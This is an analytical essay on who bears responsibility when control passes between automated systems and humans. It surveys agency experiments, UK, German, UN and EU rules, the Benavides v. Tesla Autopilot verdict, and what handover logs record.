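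In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues had 13 people without flying expertise steer a simulated aircraft around other traffic. At the lowest level of automation, participants chose a new heading, entered it and pressed a button to carry it out. At the next level the computer chose the heading, at the third it also entered it, and at the highest it did everything. The more the computer did, the less participants felt they had caused the manoeuvre, and the longer they judged the delay before its result. They felt less agency when they only pressed the button than when they had also chosen the heading, although the aircraft didn't turn until they pressed it. Someone who approves an AI agent's action is in a similar position.

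Studies of joint control disagree on whether a machine partner reduces people's sense of agency. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way* describes an experiment by Obhi and Hall in which people tapped a pad to produce a tone. Those paired with a computer showed no intentional binding, even when they were convinced they had caused the tone. But Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, found no overall difference in binding between people who pressed a physically linked button alone, with another person or with a computer. In human pairs, people who felt more agency showed stronger binding, consistent with one partner leading and the other following. In pairs with a computer, sense of agency and binding were unrelated.

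People's sense of agency may depend more on whether they agree than on who leads. According to *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, when two people had the same intention, both the one who decided and the one who followed felt strong agency, but when their intentions conflicted, only the one who decided did. If this also applies to machines, a driver may feel little agency when the car steers against her intention, even if she has both hands on the wheel.

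Faas and colleagues tested how a lack of choice affects people's sense of responsibility after a handover. In their experiment, 274 people watched videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble ten times. Each time, a sound marked the handover, and ten seconds later the person had up to seven seconds to choose among six actions or reject them all. For some people, an AI system had blocked two, four or five of the six. In the last round, every action led to a crash.

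People with only one available action felt significantly less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six, and there was no clear difference among those three groups. People with one option did not hold the developer more responsible, so some of the responsibility seemed to disappear. They could still reject the action, but participants rejected all the options in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because that wouldn't have saved the drone.

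Their reaction was reasonable, since someone with one option has little control. But it creates a problem for designers, because the people with one option also made the most accurate decisions before the final crash, when the only action left was the right one. The AI made them more successful by removing the choice that would have made them responsible. A company that wants a human overseer mainly so that someone can be responsible shouldn't also leave her with only one option.

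Everyone in this experiment had the same amount of time, so it can't show how responsibility depends on how much time a person has. Researchers could test this by giving people one, three or ten seconds of control before the same crash, then asking them and onlookers who was to blame. If onlookers blamed the people with one second as much as those with ten, that would be much more direct evidence of a moral crumple zone than the car stories.

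## How law and records assign liability after a switch

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a driver's criminal liability depends partly on how much time they had to respond. The Act covers self-driving systems that need a person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge" while the system is on. The UK government's December 2025 call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, explains that this person must be awake, licensed and fit to drive but need not watch the road. They may use the car's built-in screen but not a mobile phone. A company must take responsibility for how the car drives.

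The car starts a handover with a transition demand, which gives the user-in-charge a set time (the transition period) to take control. The government must require cars to keep driving safely and legally during this period, alert her again when the period ends, and respond safely if she still hasn't taken over.

Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), protects her from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. She remains immune after taking over if an offence results from something the car did before the switch, unless her own driving afterwards fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver. If she doesn't take over, the immunity normally ends when the transition period does.

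The driver in the motorway example received a signal four seconds before the crash and had control for the last second. With a ten-second transition period, she would be immune unless a careful driver could have avoided the crash in that second. She would also be immune if she had never touched the wheel. The Act removes most of the unfairness of blaming whoever led at the moment of harm. But waiting is still slightly safer legally, because taking over early makes her answerable for her own driving.

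To claim the immunity, she must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended, which would be hard without the car's log. It is easier for her to argue that the car failed to respond safely when she did not take over, because she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

Compensation follows separate rules. If a self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victims, who can include the person in the driving seat, and may then recover the money from the manufacturer. If that person was driving and at fault, an ordinary policy doesn't cover their own injuries. The call for evidence sorts claims by whether the system was active when the collision happened. Applied strictly, this test would treat a driver who had been in control for one second the same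 as one who had been driving for an hour.

Nobody can rely on the new immunity yet, because it covers only authorised cars and the authorisation scheme has not started. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that a separate permit scheme for driverless passenger services began in May 2026. In October, companies were testing such services in London but had not launched them, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026).

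### Germany and the ten-second rule

Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, a person who switches on an automated driving system has still counted as the driver since 2017. She may turn her attention away from the traffic, but she must take over without delay when the system prompts her to, or even without a prompt when it should be obvious to her from the circumstances that the system is no longer fit to drive. A 2021 amendment also allows cars to drive without anyone at the wheel in approved areas if a technical supervisor oversees them remotely.

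The car's keeper, usually its owner, is liable to people the car injures, whether a person or the software was driving. The driver can avoid liability by showing that she was not at fault. Victims can therefore get compensation before anyone has established who was driving. That question matters mainly when the insurer, the driver and the manufacturer divide the cost.

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, sets technical requirements for automated lane-keeping in the countries that apply it. A car must normally give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before it begins a manoeuvre to stop safely, though it may begin at once after a severe failure. Ten seconds is much longer than the average takeover time but shorter than the slowest times in the Southampton simulator study. Britain has not decided whether to set its own minimum. The UK government said in December 2025 that a draft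 UN regulation for a wider range of automated driving systems leaves the manufacturer to justify how long the driver gets to respond.

Regulation 157 also requires the car to store a time-stamped record of when the system switches on or off, when it prompts the driver to take over, and when the driver overrides it.

### Benavides v. Tesla

None of these protections for inattentive drivers would have covered George McGee, whose car required a driver to watch the road throughout. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes what happened in Key Largo on 25 April 2019. McGee was using Autopilot in his Tesla Model S. He pressed the accelerator and raised the speed to 62 miles per hour, above Autopilot's limit of 45 for that road, while the car kept steering. Then he dropped his phone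 and reached down for it.

The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not sound a warning or brake. It hit the Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the collision, with a visual alert and no stated cause. At 62 miles per hour, the car travelled about 46 metres in that time. Stopping would have taken roughly 48 metres of hard braking, even if McGee had reacted instantly. But he admitted that if he had been watching, he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, which is about 11 seconds at that speed. He also accepted that driving safely was his responsibility.

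Tesla also had earlier chances to act. In three months, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. According to the owner's manual, automated steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on this two-lane road.

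Judge Beth Bloom let the main claims go to trial. She held that McGee's admission did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025). In August 2025, the jury put 33 per cent of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). McGee had already settled a separate suit, so he was not a defendant in the trial (Fortune, 2025).

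Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* breaks down what the jury ordered Tesla to pay:

| Award against Tesla | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides Leon's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages, shared between them | $200 million |

If the compensation is a third of the total loss, the jury valued that loss at about $129 million. Tesla reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial.

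Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee was the sole cause and that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. The judge refused in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked a federal appeals court to cancel the award or apply the cap. Applying the cap would reduce the total to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that also wants the verdict overturned, still listed the appeal as pending in August.

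McGee was formally in charge the whole time, and the jury gave him two thirds of the fault. But that did not clear Tesla of liability for a design that, in the jury's view, encouraged inattention. A moral crumple zone is therefore not inevitable, even when the human is legally the driver. However, this was one jury's verdict and does not bind other courts. It also took six years and a federal trial, which few victims could sustain.

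### General rules and a surgical robot

No comparable statute sets out what happens when a surgical robot returns control, so courts would have to apply broader rules. Suppose a robot is placing a clip on an artery when its position estimate becomes uncertain. It signals the surgeon but keeps working until she takes the controls. Just over a second later, the arm completes a movement the robot commanded before the handover, and the artery tears.

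Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can override and stop them. Overseers must also be able to understand a system's limits and notice when it malfunctions. An arm that continues the robot's movement after the surgeon takes over would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. The EU has postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for many high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Article 14 would therefore not yet cover the robot.

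Regulators enforce the AI Act with fines, but the Act does not itself entitle the injured patient to compensation. She could seek compensation from the manufacturer under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. The Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after that date. A robot sold earlier generally stays under the old rules.

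The patient would have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's log, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply. The court must also presume a defect if the robot didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. Once Article 14 applies, a badly designed handover could therefore help the patient win. If the surgeon also made a mistake, the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation, though it may be able to recover part of it from the surgeon or hospital. National law determines whether the surgeon or hospital was negligent.

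California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Neither the manufacturer nor the hospital could therefore escape liability by blaming the robot's independent decision. They could still dispute causation or argue that someone else was at fault. The manufacturer could argue, for example, that the surgeon had the controls when the artery tore, so the law does not by itself protect her from being blamed.

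*The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) proposes "Robo-Terms" to clarify such cases in advance. They are modelled on Incoterms, the standard terms that allocate duties between buyers and sellers in international trade. A hospital and manufacturer could use Robo-Terms to agree who is responsible for the arm's unfinished movements. The contract would help them divide the cost, but under the Directive the manufacturer couldn't use it to defeat the patient's claim.

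### What a record must contain

An investigator needs to know who led before and after the switch, what triggered it, when each step happened, what warning the system gave, and what each party did. Existing records cover different parts of this:

| Record | State and trigger | Time and warning | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated-driving record under Regulation 157 | System on or off, with a category of reason | Time of each event, including the request to take over | Driver overrides and the car's emergency manoeuvres |
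| Ordinary event data recorder | Usually neither | A few seconds around a crash, usually without the request | Speed, acceleration and braking |
| Surgical robot log | Varies by manufacturer | Varies by manufacturer | Often instrument movements and use of the controls |
| Reversal Register (proposed) | Both, with the thresholds in force | Explanations shown, but no time in the published list of fields | Actions by human and AI |

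The Reversal Register in *Human–AI Handovers* also names the people and systems involved and records the outcome, if known. It gives the best account of why the lead changed, but it does not record times, so it could not show whether a surgeon had one second or one minute to act.

An entry for the torn artery, with invented values and times added, might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Gallbladder removal, second clip on the artery |
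| Actors | Surgeon 14; robot 3, software version 5.2 |
| State | AI leads, then human leads |
| Trigger | Contextual judgement: uncertainty 0.41, threshold 0.30 |
| Trigger detected | 10:42:07.2 |
| Warning given | 10:42:07.8, tone and message "Clip position uncertain" |
| Robot's last command | 10:42:09.6, move left for 2 seconds |
| Surgeon takes control | 10:42:10.1 |
| Surgeon's action | 10:42:10.9, moves the hand control right |
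| Outcome | 10:42:11.3, artery tears while the arm is moving left |

The surgeon is the obvious person to blame if we look only at the state, which had her in charge. The commands suggest the robot was at fault, because the arm was still moving left after she had steered right. The times also separate the software's 0.6-second delay from her 2.3-second response, and show that she had nominal control for only 1.2 seconds.

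### Who holds the data, and for how long

The manufacturer often controls the record that could show its product was at fault. According to The Washington Post, Tesla said it could not find key data from the Benavides crash, and a hacker working for the plaintiffs then recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied deliberately withholding the data. The British government has accepted in principle that whoever controls a car's data should have to give insurers what they need to settle a claim fairly, but it has not yet made this a requirement.

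Records can also disappear before anyone sues. Germany requires deletion of the data on control changes after six months, or three years if the car was in an accident. The AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, once those duties apply. Britain is considering 39 months, which covers the usual three-year limit for injury claims plus three months to retrieve the data. Benavides Leon's family sued after two years. Angulo sued almost 40 months after the crash, under Florida's longer time limit, so even the period Britain is considering would have been slightly too short for him.

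### The last seconds

Many event data recorders save about five seconds before a crash. If a car gives the driver ten seconds' warning to take over, the recording may start after that request and show the driver in control without showing why. Regulation 157's separate record would include the request, but it allows each time stamp to be off by up to a second. The motorway driver took the wheel one second before the crash, but the recorded time in control might be anywhere from zero to three seconds.

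A system that switches itself off just before impact can also make the human look like the only driver. To account for this, American safety regulators ask in their crash-reporting rules whether the automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. In the Benavides case, though, the two sides knew that Autopilot had been on but still disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled automatic braking. A useful record would list which functions were active, not just whether the system was on.

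### Control without the ability to act

Even a complete log shows only who had control and what they did. After a fatal Texas crash, investigators found that a Tesla driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. That finding establishes which input took priority, but not whether the driver meant to accelerate, mistook the pedal or had a medical emergency.

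More sensors can narrow the gap. A camera facing the driver could show whether she was looking at the road, and a recording of the surgeon's screen could show whether the robot's next movement was visible to her. But investigators would still have to compare each woman's response with what a competent person could have done. In the case of the torn artery, they could give other surgeons the same view on a simulator and the same 1.2 seconds to respond. If hardly any of them stopped the arm, the surgeon's name in the "human leads" field would be a poor reason to hold her liable.
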